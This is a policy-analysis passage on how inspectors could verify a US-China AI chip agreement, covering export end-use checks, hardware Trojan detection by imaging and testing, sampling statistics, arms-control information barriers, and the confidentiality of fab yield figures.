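American officials have visited Chinese companies for decades to check on exported equipment. In an end-use check, a BIS officer confirms that the item is where the buyer said it would be and that the buyer is using it as agreed. Regular checks began after a 1998 summit in Beijing. By October 2000 there had been 100, mostly on high-performance computers.

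In 2004 the two commerce ministries agreed on procedures for the visits and a way to discuss disputes, according to the American summary, *JCCT outcomes and signing descriptions* (2004). The agreement is classified, so people outside government can't easily learn how it deals with trade secrets.

The agreement didn't guarantee access. Before October 2022, China had allowed no checks for more than two years, a BIS official said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). BIS already had an Unverified List of companies it could not check. It then adopted a policy that let it move a company from that list to the much harsher Entity List if the company's government blocked a check for 60 days. The South China Morning Post reported that BIS's staff in Beijing suddenly became busy, and BIS completed more than 130 checks in the first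 year.

This is good evidence that a deadline with a penalty can secure access in China, but the approach would be hard to repeat at SMIC, which is already on the Entity List. A chip agreement would need to offer SMIC a benefit or threaten a different penalty.

Some of the delays were on the American side. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks that BIS had approved in China and Hong Kong over five years, about one for every 14,600 exports. Ninety-nine were still open, and officers had never carried out 23 of them. BIS's managers learned of this from the auditors, partly because their computer system could not send reminders about overdue checks. BIS accepted the recommendations but disputed the finding that its enforcement had been inadequate, arguing that these checks are only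 part of its work.

An inspectorate with a few dozen fabs could keep track of its visits more easily, but its findings would be of little use if nobody acted on them. In 13 cases, the US Bureau of Industry and Security failed to put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on its watch list.

End-use checks pose fairly little risk to trade secrets because the officer needs to see only one machine and its serial number. For the same reason, the officer learns little about what else is in the building.

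Inspectors can be fooled. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly smuggled AI servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas bearing copied labels and serial numbers to deceive inspectors. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

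Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the identity of the people who meet them, look for labels that have been tampered with, and physically test that the equipment works. Inspectors could not safely handle a production machine in a fab, but they could watch it accept a carrier and return it later. This would show that the machine was at least running, and its screen could stay covered.

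### On-site reviews at approved fabs

The United States came closer to inspecting Chinese fabs through a programme for trusted buyers. The Federal Register's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) created "validated end user" status, which let approved Chinese companies receive specified American goods without a licence for each shipment.

The chipmakers SMIC and Shanghai Hua Hong NEC were among the first five Chinese firms to receive validated end-user (VEU) status, according to FreightWaves' *Commerce approves first 5 Chinese firms for VEU status*. BIS looked at whether each company had worked only for civilian purposes and obeyed export rules. In return for easier imports, the companies had to accept reviews of their records and visits by American officials.

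The companies agreed to the visits, but *Export Controls* (2008), a report by the US Congress's auditing office, GAO, found that the Commerce Department had approved them without first agreeing with China on how the visits would work. FreightWaves' *GAO calls on Commerce to suspend VEU program* reports that China asked the department to approve no more companies until the two sides had settled the terms.

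The department wanted to use the 2004 agreement in the meantime. GAO objected that this would require a Chinese government statement for shipments, bringing back some of the paperwork the programme was supposed to remove. The on-site reviews were meant to be more thorough than ordinary end-use checks, but the department had only draft procedures for them. GAO recommended suspending the programme in China, but the department disagreed.

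By June 2008, only one of the three approved companies in the chip industry had received equipment under the programme. A treaty inspection would also require both SMIC and its government to accept its terms, and both should ideally sign before anyone announces that inspections have begun.

GAO's own staff had an easier time when they travelled to Beijing and Shanghai to visit companies that had bought American chip-making equipment. SMIC and other fabs supplied data on the smallest features they could make, which GAO used to compare China with the United States. SMIC is much more guarded now. It was probably open in 2008 in large part because it was trying to buy more American machines and the United States was willing to sell them.

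Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC later held the same status for their fabs in China. They lost it at the end of 2025 and received yearly licences for 2026 instead. Yearly renewal gives the United States a regular opportunity to ask what equipment a fab has and what it needs, without a visit. These companies have a strong reason to answer because their fabs depend on export-controlled supplies, whereas SMIC's advanced fab has had to manage without many of them.

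### Packaging companies that vouch for a chip

The United States also lets some companies vouch for a chip without showing the government its design. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced this arrangement for fabs and packaging companies in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). When one of them wants to export an advanced processor, BIS presumes that the processor is a restricted chip for data centres. An approved packaging company can overcome this presumption by attesting that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

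The company estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. The Ascend 950's two compute dies total about 800 square millimetres. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly the density of Nvidia's H100, they would hold 80 billion transistors. Half that density would still give 40 billion, so even a rough estimate can put the chip on the correct side of the threshold.

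An arrangement like this would suit a chip agreement because the packaging company handles the dies anyway and no new visitor has to enter the fab. It also works when a customer lies about what a chip is for, since the lie doesn't change the size of the die. However, the attestation can't show whether the chip has a security module or how many chips the company has packaged.

Having the packaging company measure the chips would require trusting that company as well, and the United States would be unlikely to accept a Chinese packaging company's word about chips from SMIC. Inspectors could instead measure the chips themselves. They would need only the area of the dies, which a low-resolution camera can show, and the density of SMIC's process, which outsiders have already estimated by taking apart a Huawei phone processor. Measuring after packaging would also catch a designer who split an accelerator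 into several small dies to get past a camera at the fab's gate, because the dies would all be in the same package.

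## Experiments on checking features in finished chips

Measuring the dies in a packaged chip can show that it is probably an accelerator, but not that it contains a security module. To find the module, inspectors would have to test the chip electrically or look at its circuits. They could do either in a laboratory far from SMIC's machines, so the fab's recipes would be fairly safe. It is less clear how much inspectors could prove, because most published experiments used chips several generations older than the Ascend 950.

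The target can also be very small. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, one of the 40,000-transistor security blocks that Ansari describes would fill a square about 20 micrometres wide, on a die about 20 millimetres wide.

### Testing a chip electrically

The simplest test is to send the chip a random number. A working security module signs the number with its secret key, and the inspector uses the matching public key to check the signature. This takes less than a second, does no damage and reveals almost nothing about how the fab made the chip, so inspectors could test every chip the inspected state declares.

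A correct signature proves only that something holds the key. For many chips, an external machine generates the key and writes it in, so whoever runs the machine can keep a copy. A dishonest manufacturer could then put the copy in a chip that has no real security module. *ZTEE*, from the cryptocurrency company Flashbots, rejects this practice and recommends that the chip generate its own key from electrical noise or the tiny random differences between dies. But inspectors would then want to confirm that the chip has the circuit that generates the key.

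Chipmakers have a more thorough test, called a scan chain. It links the chip's registers, which hold data between calculations, into a long line. The tester loads a pattern of bits into the line, lets the chip run briefly and reads out the result. According to *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a post on hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang's blog, bunniestudios, the test is good at finding accidental defects but poor at finding deliberate changes. There are too many possible patterns to try them all, and a malicious circuit can detect that a scan is running and return the right answers until it ends. Designers also keep the test patterns secret, because the patterns and results reveal how the chip works.

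A 2016 experiment at the University of Michigan showed how small a malicious circuit can be. The researchers built a 65-nanometre processor with a backdoor about the size of a single logic gate, and ordinary benchmark programs did not set it off. An inspector who relied on those programs would have missed it every time. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, recommend electrical testing as a cheap routine check, but not as a substitute for looking at the circuits. (A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip.)

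### Photographing a chip through its back

Silicon blocks visible light but lets through infrared light with a wavelength above roughly 1,000 nanometres. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, used this to photograph circuits through the back of the chip with an infrared lamp and an ordinary digital camera whose infrared-blocking filter had been removed. The light passes through the silicon, reflects off the lowest layer of metal and returns to the camera. The method does not damage the chip, which can stay on its circuit board.

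The back of the silicon has to be exposed for the photographs, as it is in many phone chips and in flip-chip packages, where the die lies face down. If the Ascend 950's package has a lid, inspectors could take the photographs at the packaging plant before the lid goes on.

The wavelength of the light limits the detail to about a micrometre. In Huang's photographs of a touchscreen controller and a 55-nanometre processor, the memory blocks and other large structures are easy to recognise, but most individual logic gates are too small to see. By 2024 Huang had automated the process, and the machine could image a square millimetre in seconds. At ten seconds per square millimetre, a 400-square-millimetre die would take a little over an hour.

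bunniestudios compares two chips photographed on this machine. On a 130-nanometre chip, there is a reasonable chance of counting all the gates. On a 22-nanometre chip, the method can only limit the extra circuitry to a couple of dozen flip-flops, which are circuits that each store one bit. Huang therefore wants to combine the photographs with scan chains. A circuit that fakes the right answers to a demanding scan needs a fair number of gates, and the photographs limit how many gates there is room for. These are an inventor's estimates and not results from a blind test, so there is no detection rate or false-alarm rate to go with them.

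A more recent test concerned hidden memory, which an attacker could use to store malicious code. bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) examines infrared images of the Baochip-1x, a 22-nanometre chip with partly public source code. The number of memory blocks in the images matched the source code, and an extra block would have been obvious. But someone with the fab's help could perhaps add a row inside a block to hide a few dozen bytes, which is enough for a copy of a secret key.

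On an Ascend 950, a security block 20 micrometres wide would be only about 20 distinguishable points across. An inspector could see some logic in the right place, but not what it did. The method would be more useful for checking that a thousand chips have the same large-scale layout as one a laboratory has already examined closely.

Infrared photographs show the designer's floor plan, including the amount of memory and the number of cores, which Huawei might not want to reveal before a chip goes on sale. They reveal nothing about recipes and little about the process flow.

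### Grinding a chip down for the electron microscope

An electron microscope can show much smaller features, but exposing them destroys the chip. The best test of this method is the contest in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which Puschner, Moos and colleagues ran on four chips from the 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre generations.

The researchers had both the chips and the design files, because Moos had designed the chips during a PhD. They could not add Trojans to finished chips, so one team secretly changed the design files. It made ten changes per chip to the standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers assemble a chip's logic. In four places, the altered file showed only filler where the chip had a working cell, and in the other six it showed a different cell from the one in the chip. Across the four chips, the 40 changes affected about 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells.

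The other team had to find them. It milled away the package, etched away the silicon from the back and photographed the lowest layer of the circuit in thousands of overlapping images. Software lined up the images with the design file and compared the two cell by cell.

The team found all 16 added cells, with 21 false alarms. It found 21 of the 24 replaced cells, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. Dorschel and colleagues later analysed the same images with a different method and missed none. The table covers only the replaced cells, which were harder to find.

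| Chip generation | Area examined | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | False alarms in 2026 | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.1 mm² | 6 of 6 | 136 | 30 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 1.8 mm² | 6 of 6 | 6 | Over 5,000 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 1.1 mm² | 6 of 6 | 11 | 16 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1.0 mm² | 3 of 6 | 343 | 91 | 36 hours |

These are good results for cells a few micrometres wide or less, but six changes per chip is a small sample. Even a method that missed a third of all replacements would have about a 9% chance of finding all six. The answers were already public when Dorschel and colleagues did their analysis, so theirs wasn't a blind test.

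Many of the false alarms came from dirt. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that a single hair or speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The researchers expect a clean room and a microscope designed for chips to help.

Even with better images, some changes could be missed. The team that changed the files had placed its changes at random, whereas a real attacker would choose cells that are hard to tell apart. Dorschel and colleagues looked for such cells by comparing the positions of the vias, the tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots. They averaged up to 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise. In the 28-nanometre chip they found five pairs of cells that do different jobs but have the same pattern of dots. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one such pair each, and the 65-nanometre chip had none that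 matched perfectly. When the researchers tested swaps between the cells in the matching pairs, their software missed most of them.

Dorschel and colleagues recommend leaving the lookalike cells out of the design, which requires the designer's cooperation. In the 28-nanometre case, this would mean avoiding nine types of cell, at negligible cost. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would then stand out from its neighbours. A chip agreement could include a list of permitted cells for the security module.

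The images show only the lowest layer, so they would probably still miss a change to the wiring above it. They also don't show the changes to charged atoms that Cankaya warns about. An electron microscope can sometimes reveal these changes, as it did in a 2014 experiment that Dorschel and colleagues cite. But they expect that doing this evenly across an entire die would be expensive and difficult.

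Neither study included a chip newer than 28 nanometres. Commercial laboratories do take apart 7-nanometre-class chips, so the imaging is possible, but nobody seems to have published a detection rate for them. Dorschel and colleagues predict that lookalike cells will become more common as chips shrink.

Die size is a more immediate problem. At the speed of the 28-nanometre test, one microscope would need about 20 months to cover an Ascend 950 compute die, and the 2026 method would produce tens of thousands of false alarms. Checking only the security blocks would be far quicker. Once the laboratory had prepared the die, imaging one block would take about a minute, and imaging ten thousand blocks, which would cover about four square millimetres, would take about six days. This would confirm that the blocks were there and had the right cells, but it would not rule out a circuit elsewhere on the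 die that bypassed them.

The microscope shows the inspector much the same things as a commercial teardown would, including transistor dimensions and the shapes of the fab's standard cells, but not the recipes used to make them.

### Using X-rays from a particle accelerator

X-ray ptychography produces a three-dimensional image of a chip, including the wiring that the Bochum images do not show. A narrow X-ray beam scans the sample at many overlapping spots, and a computer reconstructs the structure from how the X-rays scatter. The beam has to come from a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator the size of a large building.

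The best-known experiment took place at the Swiss Light Source in 2017. Researchers used X-rays to image part of a chip whose design they knew, and checked the image against it. They then imaged part of a 22-nanometre Intel processor whose design they didn't know. The images showed details as small as about 15 nanometres. In 2024 a team there reached about 4 nanometres on a sample from a 7-nanometre AMD processor. X-ray imaging is therefore the only one of these techniques with a published demonstration on a chip roughly as dense as the Ascend 950. But nobody in these experiments hid changes for the researchers to find, so there is again no detection rate.

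In the 2017 experiment, the researchers had to cut a pillar about 10 micrometres wide out of the chip, although people often call the method non-destructive because the beam doesn't strip away layers. A later version only requires thinning the chip, but few owners would want to put a thinned chip back into service.

It is also very slow. bunniestudios gives a second-hand figure of about three hours for 20 cubic micrometres. At that rate, a security block 20 micrometres wide and 5 micrometres deep would take about 12 days, and a whole die would take tens of thousands of years. Newer equipment may be much faster, but it would have to be thousands of times faster to make whole dies practical.

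| Method | Newest chip in the experiments above | Time for one security block | Damage | What else the inspector sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical test | 65 nm (Trojan missed) | Under a second | None | Almost nothing, unless the test uses scan chains |
| Infrared photograph | 22 nm | Seconds | None | Floor plan |
| Electron microscope | 28 nm | A minute, plus preparation | Chip destroyed | Cells and transistor dimensions |
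| X-ray ptychography | 7 nm | About 12 days | Sample cut out or chip thinned | Wiring and the shape of every layer |

X-rays would reveal the most about the process. For example, they could show how much a deep hole narrows towards the bottom, though not the recipe that produced it.

Putting the security module on a separate die from an older generation, such as 28 nanometres, would make these checks easier. Huang intends infrared inspection for such chips, and the Bochum experiments included 28-nanometre chips. But a separate component is easier to leave out or disconnect, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Part II* of their report series. A module on the main die is made with the same reticles as the rest of the processor, so nobody can divert the processor before the module is added.

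### What to compare the chip with

An image of a chip is of little use to inspectors unless they know what the chip should look like. In the Bochum experiments, the designer supplied the reference file and the researchers trusted the original design. This makes sense for a company that worries its fab might alter its design. Under a chip agreement, Huawei would supply the file, and the United States might distrust Huawei as well as the fab. The comparison would miss a backdoor that was already in the design file, because the chip would match the file.

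Inspectors could compare chips with one another instead of with the file. This would expose a few odd chips in a batch, but as Flashbots points out, it fails if every chip has the same Trojan.

Publishing only the security module's design would be a better basis for trust. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the module in its own block on the chip and making its design open source so that outsiders can audit it, while the rest of the chip stays secret. Aarne and Petrie add that suspicious states could design the module together and make each other justify every choice, which would leave fewer places to hide a weakness. They cite long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

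But a public design doesn't include the chip's physical layout. Engineers write the logic as code, and software converts it into a layout using the fab's design kit, which contains the shapes of the standard cells and the rules for placing them. Fabs keep these kits secret because they reveal details of the process. Their confidentiality agreements usually cover the finished layout too, so Huawei probably couldn't publish the layout of even an open-source module without SMIC's permission. According to Flashbots, the most advanced process with an open kit was 130 nanometres, though it expected fabs to open some kits for processes of around 28 nanometres.

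Flashbots suggests that the fab could let a few selected experts see its design kit and the chip's layout. The experts would confirm that the layout follows from the public design and that an image of a real chip matches the layout. Inspectors could then use the approved image as their reference. If the fab chose all the experts, the other side would have little reason to believe them, so each side would presumably want to appoint some. SMIC would have to show the experts its design kit, but not its recipes or the fab floor.

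Flashbots warns that a fab that keeps its layouts secret probably won't want anyone to circulate images that provably match them, and could stop serving customers who allow this. A treaty could oblige SMIC to accept the images, but limiting them to the security module would be wise.

### How many chips to test

A laboratory that destroys the chips it examines can examine only a sample. Ansari considers the main danger from a state to be a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture that ends up in every chip of a production run. Inspectors could then find it by examining a single chip, if their method was good enough. Sampling matters more when a state mixes a few non-compliant chips with many compliant ones.

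If inspectors pick each chip with probability *r*, and there are *n* bad chips, the chance of picking at least one bad chip is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Aarne and Petrie suggest a rate of 1 in 1,000, which gives a 63% chance if there are 1,000 bad chips. (Their footnote mistakenly describes the formula as the chance of picking none, but explains the 63% correctly.) The chance falls to about 10% with 100 bad chips and rises to 90% with about 2,300.

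Baker asks how many chips inspectors need to draw. For a single round of inspection, they need log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *M*/*N*) chips, where *p* is the desired chance of drawing at least one bad chip, *M* is the number of bad chips and *N* is the total. Epoch AI's estimate of this year's Ascend 950 production is close to a million chips.

| Bad chips in a million | Random draws for a 90% chance of picking one |
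|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 229 |
| 1,000 | About 2,300 |
| 100 | About 23,000 |

Testing 229 chips looks manageable, since one microscope, taking 36 hours to image one square millimetre of each chip, would need a little under a year. Testing 23,000 chips that way would take about 95 years, so only electrical tests or infrared photographs would be realistic for that many. Even 100 bad chips could matter, because the MIRI draft sets a limit of 16 H100s.

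The formulas also assume that the test detects every bad chip tested. If it detects only half, as with the replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip in 2023, inspectors need about 459 draws instead of 229. If the attacker used lookalike cells that the microscope can't distinguish from the originals, more draws won't help.

The inspectors should also choose the chips themselves, and the choice has to be random. An inspector could generate random serial numbers on the spot and ask for those chips, which would prevent the plant from offering a tray of good ones. Someone has to watch the chips until the test, because the plant could otherwise replace them on the way to the laboratory.

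The most demanding assumption is that the bad chips are among those the inspectors can choose from. Inspectors could not select chips from an undeclared batch, so finding those chips requires a reliable count.

Destroying a chip also destroys the evidence, so if a laboratory reported a Trojan, China could say that the image came from a different chip or that the laboratory had faked it. Flashbots raises this problem for any destructive method, since a false report could frame an innocent manufacturer. Inspectors might reduce the risk by taking two chips from the same wafer each time and sealing one in a container that neither side could open alone. Both chips would normally be made with the same reticles, so a second laboratory could look for the same change in the spare.

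The laboratories need checking too. Flashbots proposes assigning chips to them at random, sending some chips to a second laboratory, and including a few chips that should fail. Aarne and Petrie also propose assigning finished devices to customers at random, so that someone who had compromised a batch couldn't arrange to buy it.

### Showing the result but not the image

SMIC and Huawei might accept a test of an unreleased chip if an information barrier hid the measurements and showed the inspectors only whether the chip had passed. Nuclear weapons researchers have built such devices. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated one to a Russian delegation, using a weapon's plutonium component in a closed container. Instruments measured the component's radiation, but instead of the measurements the visitors saw lights that showed whether it passed six tests, such as whether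 it contained plutonium and whether it contained more than an agreed amount.

For chips, a barrier around an electrical test should be easy to build, since a small computer could send the random number, check the signature and turn on a green light. But it would protect very little, because the signature contains no secrets about the design. A barrier would be much more useful around a microscope, where the images reveal the layout. The device would then have to line up thousands of images and do the rest of an analysis that took the Bochum researchers several hours of computing per chip. It would also have to deal with hundreds of false alarms without letting a person look at the images.

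Warhead researchers have also found a way to compare two objects without recording the secret. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed it in 2014, based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The inspectors have one warhead that they believe is real, perhaps because they picked it from a deployed missile, and want to know whether a second one is the same.

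The host shines neutrons through each warhead onto a set of detectors, which count those that get through. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a real warhead would bring every total to about 1,000. For example, if 300 neutrons would reach a certain detector through a real warhead, the host loads it with 700. With a real warhead, the inspectors see a uniform result that reveals nothing about its shape. If a fake lets 500 neutrons through to that detector, the total is 1,200 and the inspectors can see the difference.

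The host could cheat by choosing starting counts that suit the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors and the inspectors decide which set goes behind which warhead. If one set suits the real warhead and the other suits the fake, the inspectors have a 50% chance of putting each set behind the wrong warhead, which exposes the cheating. After five rounds, the chance of exposing it at least once is about 97%.

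Sébastien Philippe and colleagues demonstrated the principle in 2016 with arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes instead of warheads. Their detectors contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so the measurement needed no electronics. The researchers could tell when two arrangements differed without learning what either looked like.

Nobody appears to have published a working version of this comparison for chips. Neutrons would be unsuitable because the comparison has to distinguish millions of tiny cells rather than a few thick pieces of metal. In principle, an infrared instrument could combine the light from two chips so that identical areas cancel out and only differences stay bright. But a slight misalignment would leave every edge bright, which would show the inspectors the layout. Light with a wavelength of a micrometre would also miss small changes.

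Flashbots suggests using mathematical zero-knowledge proofs instead. The fab or its chosen experts would prove that they have a secret layout that follows from the public design, and an image that matches the layout. The proofs would require a lot of computation, but Flashbots expects that a few would be enough, because inspectors could use the approved images to check other chips. This idea is still untested. The proof would also not show where the image came from, so a dishonest fab could supply an artificial image of a perfect chip and still produce a valid proof.

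### Trusting the measuring device

If a device hid its measurements, SMIC would worry that it secretly stored the images for the inspectors to recover later, and the inspectors would worry that it contained a hidden switch to turn on the green light. Each side would therefore have good reason to refuse a device that the other had built alone.

Arms control researchers have usually proposed designing the device jointly and making several identical copies. The inspectors choose one copy for the measurement and take another home to dismantle. The copy used for the measurement stays with the host, so any secrets stored in it never leave. This works best for simple devices. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a radiation detector around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, partly because nobody designing a chip then would have planned to cheat in a future warhead inspection.

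A 6502 could not handle images of a modern chip. An image of one layer of an Ascend 950 compute die would have about four trillion pixels if each were 10 nanometres wide. Reading the image at a million pixels a second, which is faster than a 6502 could manage, would take about 46 days. An electron microscope and the computer that analyses its images therefore need modern processors. Inspectors would be relying on these processors to find Trojans in other chips, although nobody had checked the processors themselves, which could also have hidden circuits.

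The technique from the Bochum experiment offers a partial solution. If inspectors had the security module's layout, they could secretly alter a few cells in the reference file before some of the tests. A working device should then report a mismatch, so inspectors could detect one rigged to always show a green light. This would work only if the host could not tell the altered files from the genuine ones. Inspectors could also use these tests to measure how many changes the device misses on 7-nanometre-class chips, which nobody seems to have done.

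For chips already on sale, the two sides could avoid the problem by not sharing a device. American and Chinese laboratories could each examine randomly chosen Ascend 950s with their own microscopes, and each would trust its own results. For unreleased chips, the inspectors might agree to seal the samples until the product went on sale. The delay would give a cheat some extra months, but the sealed chips would still contain the evidence.

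## Counting chips without revealing the yield

The reliable count that an agreement needs is itself sensitive, because it can reveal the fab's yield.

An inspector who knows how many wafers a fab starts and how many good chips it produces can work out its yield. If a fab starts 10,000 wafers in a month and each has room for 60 large dies, it could make at most 600,000 dies. If it declares 330,000 good chips with one die in each, its yield is 330,000 ÷ 600,000, or 55%. Hiding the number of dies per wafer wouldn't protect the fab, because anyone can measure the die in a sold chip and calculate how many would fit.

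The 55% is the product of two yields, which *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (Leachman, 2014) calls line yield and die yield. Line yield is the share of wafers that survive processing, and it falls when someone breaks a wafer or a machine runs the wrong recipe. Die yield is the share of dies on the surviving wafers that work. If the fab lost 500 of its 10,000 wafers during processing, the line yield would be 95% and the die yield about 58%.

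### What the number is worth

Someone who knows a fab's yield on one product can estimate its yield on others. In the simplest textbook model, the yield is e^(−*AD*), where *A* is the die area and *D* is the average number of fatal defects per unit area. TrendForce's figure of 20% for N+3, applied to a die of 4 square centimetres, implies about 0.4 defects per square centimetre. A phone processor of 1 square centimetre on the same line would then have a yield of about 67%. This is only a rough estimate, because real defects cluster and designers can often sell an accelerator with a few faulty cores switched off. Even so, a count of Ascend chips could help Huawei's competitors estimate what it costs SMIC to make their chips.

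The table assumes that SMIC processes 75,000 wafers a year for the Ascend 950, with 140 dies on each, at a cost of $10,000 per wafer. The last column shows how many more accelerators SMIC could make, at two dies each, if it declared a 20% yield but the true yield were higher.

| True yield | Wafer cost per working die | Undeclared accelerators per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $357 | 0 |
| 21% | $340 | 52,500 |
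| 25% | $286 | 262,500 |
| 30% | $238 | 525,000 |

A customer could use the middle column to demand a lower price, and a rival fab could use it to decide whether to undercut SMIC. American officials could use it to judge how much harm their export controls are doing. Inspectors would still want the yield because, as the last column shows, one percentage point of yield corresponds to 52,500 accelerators, far more than a state could leave undeclared under the MIRI draft.

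### What chipmakers withheld in 2021

During the chip shortage of 2021, the American government asked chipmakers around the world for similar figures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) covered annual sales, order backlogs, delivery times, spare capacity, and stocks of finished and half-finished products. For the products with the largest backlogs, it also covered the top three customers and each one's share of sales. It didn't cover yields. Companies could mark answers as confidential if they also supplied a public version.

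Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel companies that didn't cooperate. *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* (Lee and Yang, 2021) cites a source who said that if everything requested leaked, a client could very easily choose between chipmakers. An analyst added that South Korean companies would be taking a geopolitical risk if they told the United States about their Chinese customers.

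Nearly every major chipmaker replied, but several left out information. TSMC gave no information about specific customers, according to Bloomberg, and Samsung said its contracts prevented it from sharing such information. Kim, Kim and Jung report in *Samsung and SK Ultimately Submit Semiconductor Data* that Samsung also omitted the size of its inventory and marked its whole submission as confidential. SK Hynix reportedly grouped its inventory by industry, not by product.

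The government seems to have accepted this. Hankyoreh's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* (2021) says the government let companies report by category, such as "automotive" or "mobile", instead of naming clients. In January 2022, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) called the answers high in quality, though the department was still pressing companies that hadn't replied or whose answers were thin. The department published only combined figures, such as the fall in buyers' median stock of the scarcest chips from 40 days to less than five.

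Categories were enough because the government mainly wanted to find the bottlenecks. They could also work in a chip agreement, though they would not hide everything. A single total for all the AI accelerators made at SMIC would hide how many were Huawei's and how many were Cambricon's. But a government that also knew the number of wafers could calculate a rough average yield.

### The dispute over yields in 2023

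Yield became an issue in 2023, when the United States invited chipmakers to apply for subsidies under the CHIPS Act. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the programme, published a sample spreadsheet for an optional pre-application. In its *Pre-Application Financial Model White Paper* (2023), NIST asked applicants to explain their expected monthly output, and said the explanation might cover utilization and yields.

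NIST's *Guiding Principles for Full Application Financial Model* (2023) went further, giving the example of a fab that makes three types of wafer, with a separate capacity, price, utilization rate and yield for each. NIST wanted spreadsheets with working formulas, so that an official could lower the yield and see the effect on profits. Applicants didn't have to follow the suggestions, but too little detail could delay their applications.

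Chipmakers objected strongly to the US subsidy conditions. *S.Korea, Taiwan chipmakers express concern about US subsidy criteria* (Lee and Blanchard, 2023) quotes a South Korean source who said that experts could "tell our strategy at a glance". TSMC's chairman said that some conditions were unacceptable, without saying which. In *CHIPS Act money may not be worth the trouble* (Lee, 2023), a chipmaker's spokesperson says that published yields are mostly ballpark figures and the exact ones are confidential. Hwang Cheol-seong of Seoul National University warned that the cost figures could reveal how a company patterns its chips, and that this would badly hurt South Korean companies if it reached their American competitor Micron.

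According to NIST's *Handling of Confidential Information*, federal employees who leaked an applicant's secrets could go to prison, and only people who needed the data would see it. But the programme could share data with other parts of the government, including the Director of National Intelligence. Asia Economy's *Korea Submits Opinions on Semiconductor Act to US* reports that South Korea's chip industry association asked for fewer sensitive submissions and for non-disclosure agreements with the companies.

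The government settled the terms with each company separately. In late 2024 it finalised awards of $6.6 billion for TSMC, up to $4.745 billion for Samsung and up to $458 million for SK Hynix. An industry insider quoted in Asia Economy's *Samsung Electronics Negotiates Subsidies with U.S. Department of Commerce* had expected the detailed conditions to stay private, and outsiders don't know how precise a yield any of the companies disclosed. The government was still interested in yield, since NIST's instructions for a later funding round listed it along with utilization.

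The companies had a bargaining reason to exaggerate the harm, and they eventually took the money. Their behaviour suggests that a fab may accept questions about its yield if the answers go to one friendly government, leaks carry criminal penalties, and the fab gets billions of dollars in return. SMIC would be answering to a rival, and nobody has proposed paying it.

### Ways to report less

Calculating the yield takes two numbers, so a fab can protect it by hiding either one. But inspectors need both to notice missing chips. In the example of 10,000 wafers, the fab records 270,000 dies as scrap. If the true yield were 58%, 18,000 of those dies would work, and the declared figures would still add up.

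| Method | What the other state doesn't learn | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Count only after final test | Wafer starts, scrap and yield | Working dies that never reach the final test |
| Report a range | Exact output and yield | A diversion that fits within the range |
| Report exact totals late | Current yield | Any diversion before the report, and false scrap records afterwards |
| Let an auditor report only a match | All the figures | False records that agree with each other |
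| Commit to a log and open random entries | The unopened entries | Batches that nobody entered in the log |

Even if inspectors count chips only after the final test, the chips' serial numbers can reveal the yield. Cankaya explains that the identifier burned into a chip typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. An inspector who read all 330,000 identifiers could count about 10,000 different wafers and calculate the yield without visiting the fab. Under the agreement, each chip could instead carry a random serial number, and the fab could keep the list that links it to a wafer. The fab would also have to encrypt the original identifier, because anyone with access to the circuit board's test pins can read it.

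Rejected chips do get resold. In Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*, Nitza Basoco of the test-equipment maker Teradyne recalls customers of a previous employer returning faulty devices that someone had sold after they failed a test somewhere in the supply chain. If traders can resell rejected chips, a state could do the same with working chips that it had deliberately marked as bad.

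Even an honest fab's scrap contains some working dies. Some fabs reject a die that passes every test if its measurements are unusual compared with those of similar dies, because it may fail early. So an inspector who finds a working die in the scrap cannot assume that the fab is cheating. Destroying all the scrap under supervision would remove the temptation to pass off working dies as scrap, but the inspectors would have to know that none of it was missing.

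The packaging plant has good physical evidence of how many dies it took from each wafer. After sawing, the dies sit on a sheet of sticky film, and a machine typically picks off the good ones and leaves the rejects behind. The gaps in the film give the count, but they also show the yield, so SMIC would probably want as few people as possible to see the film.

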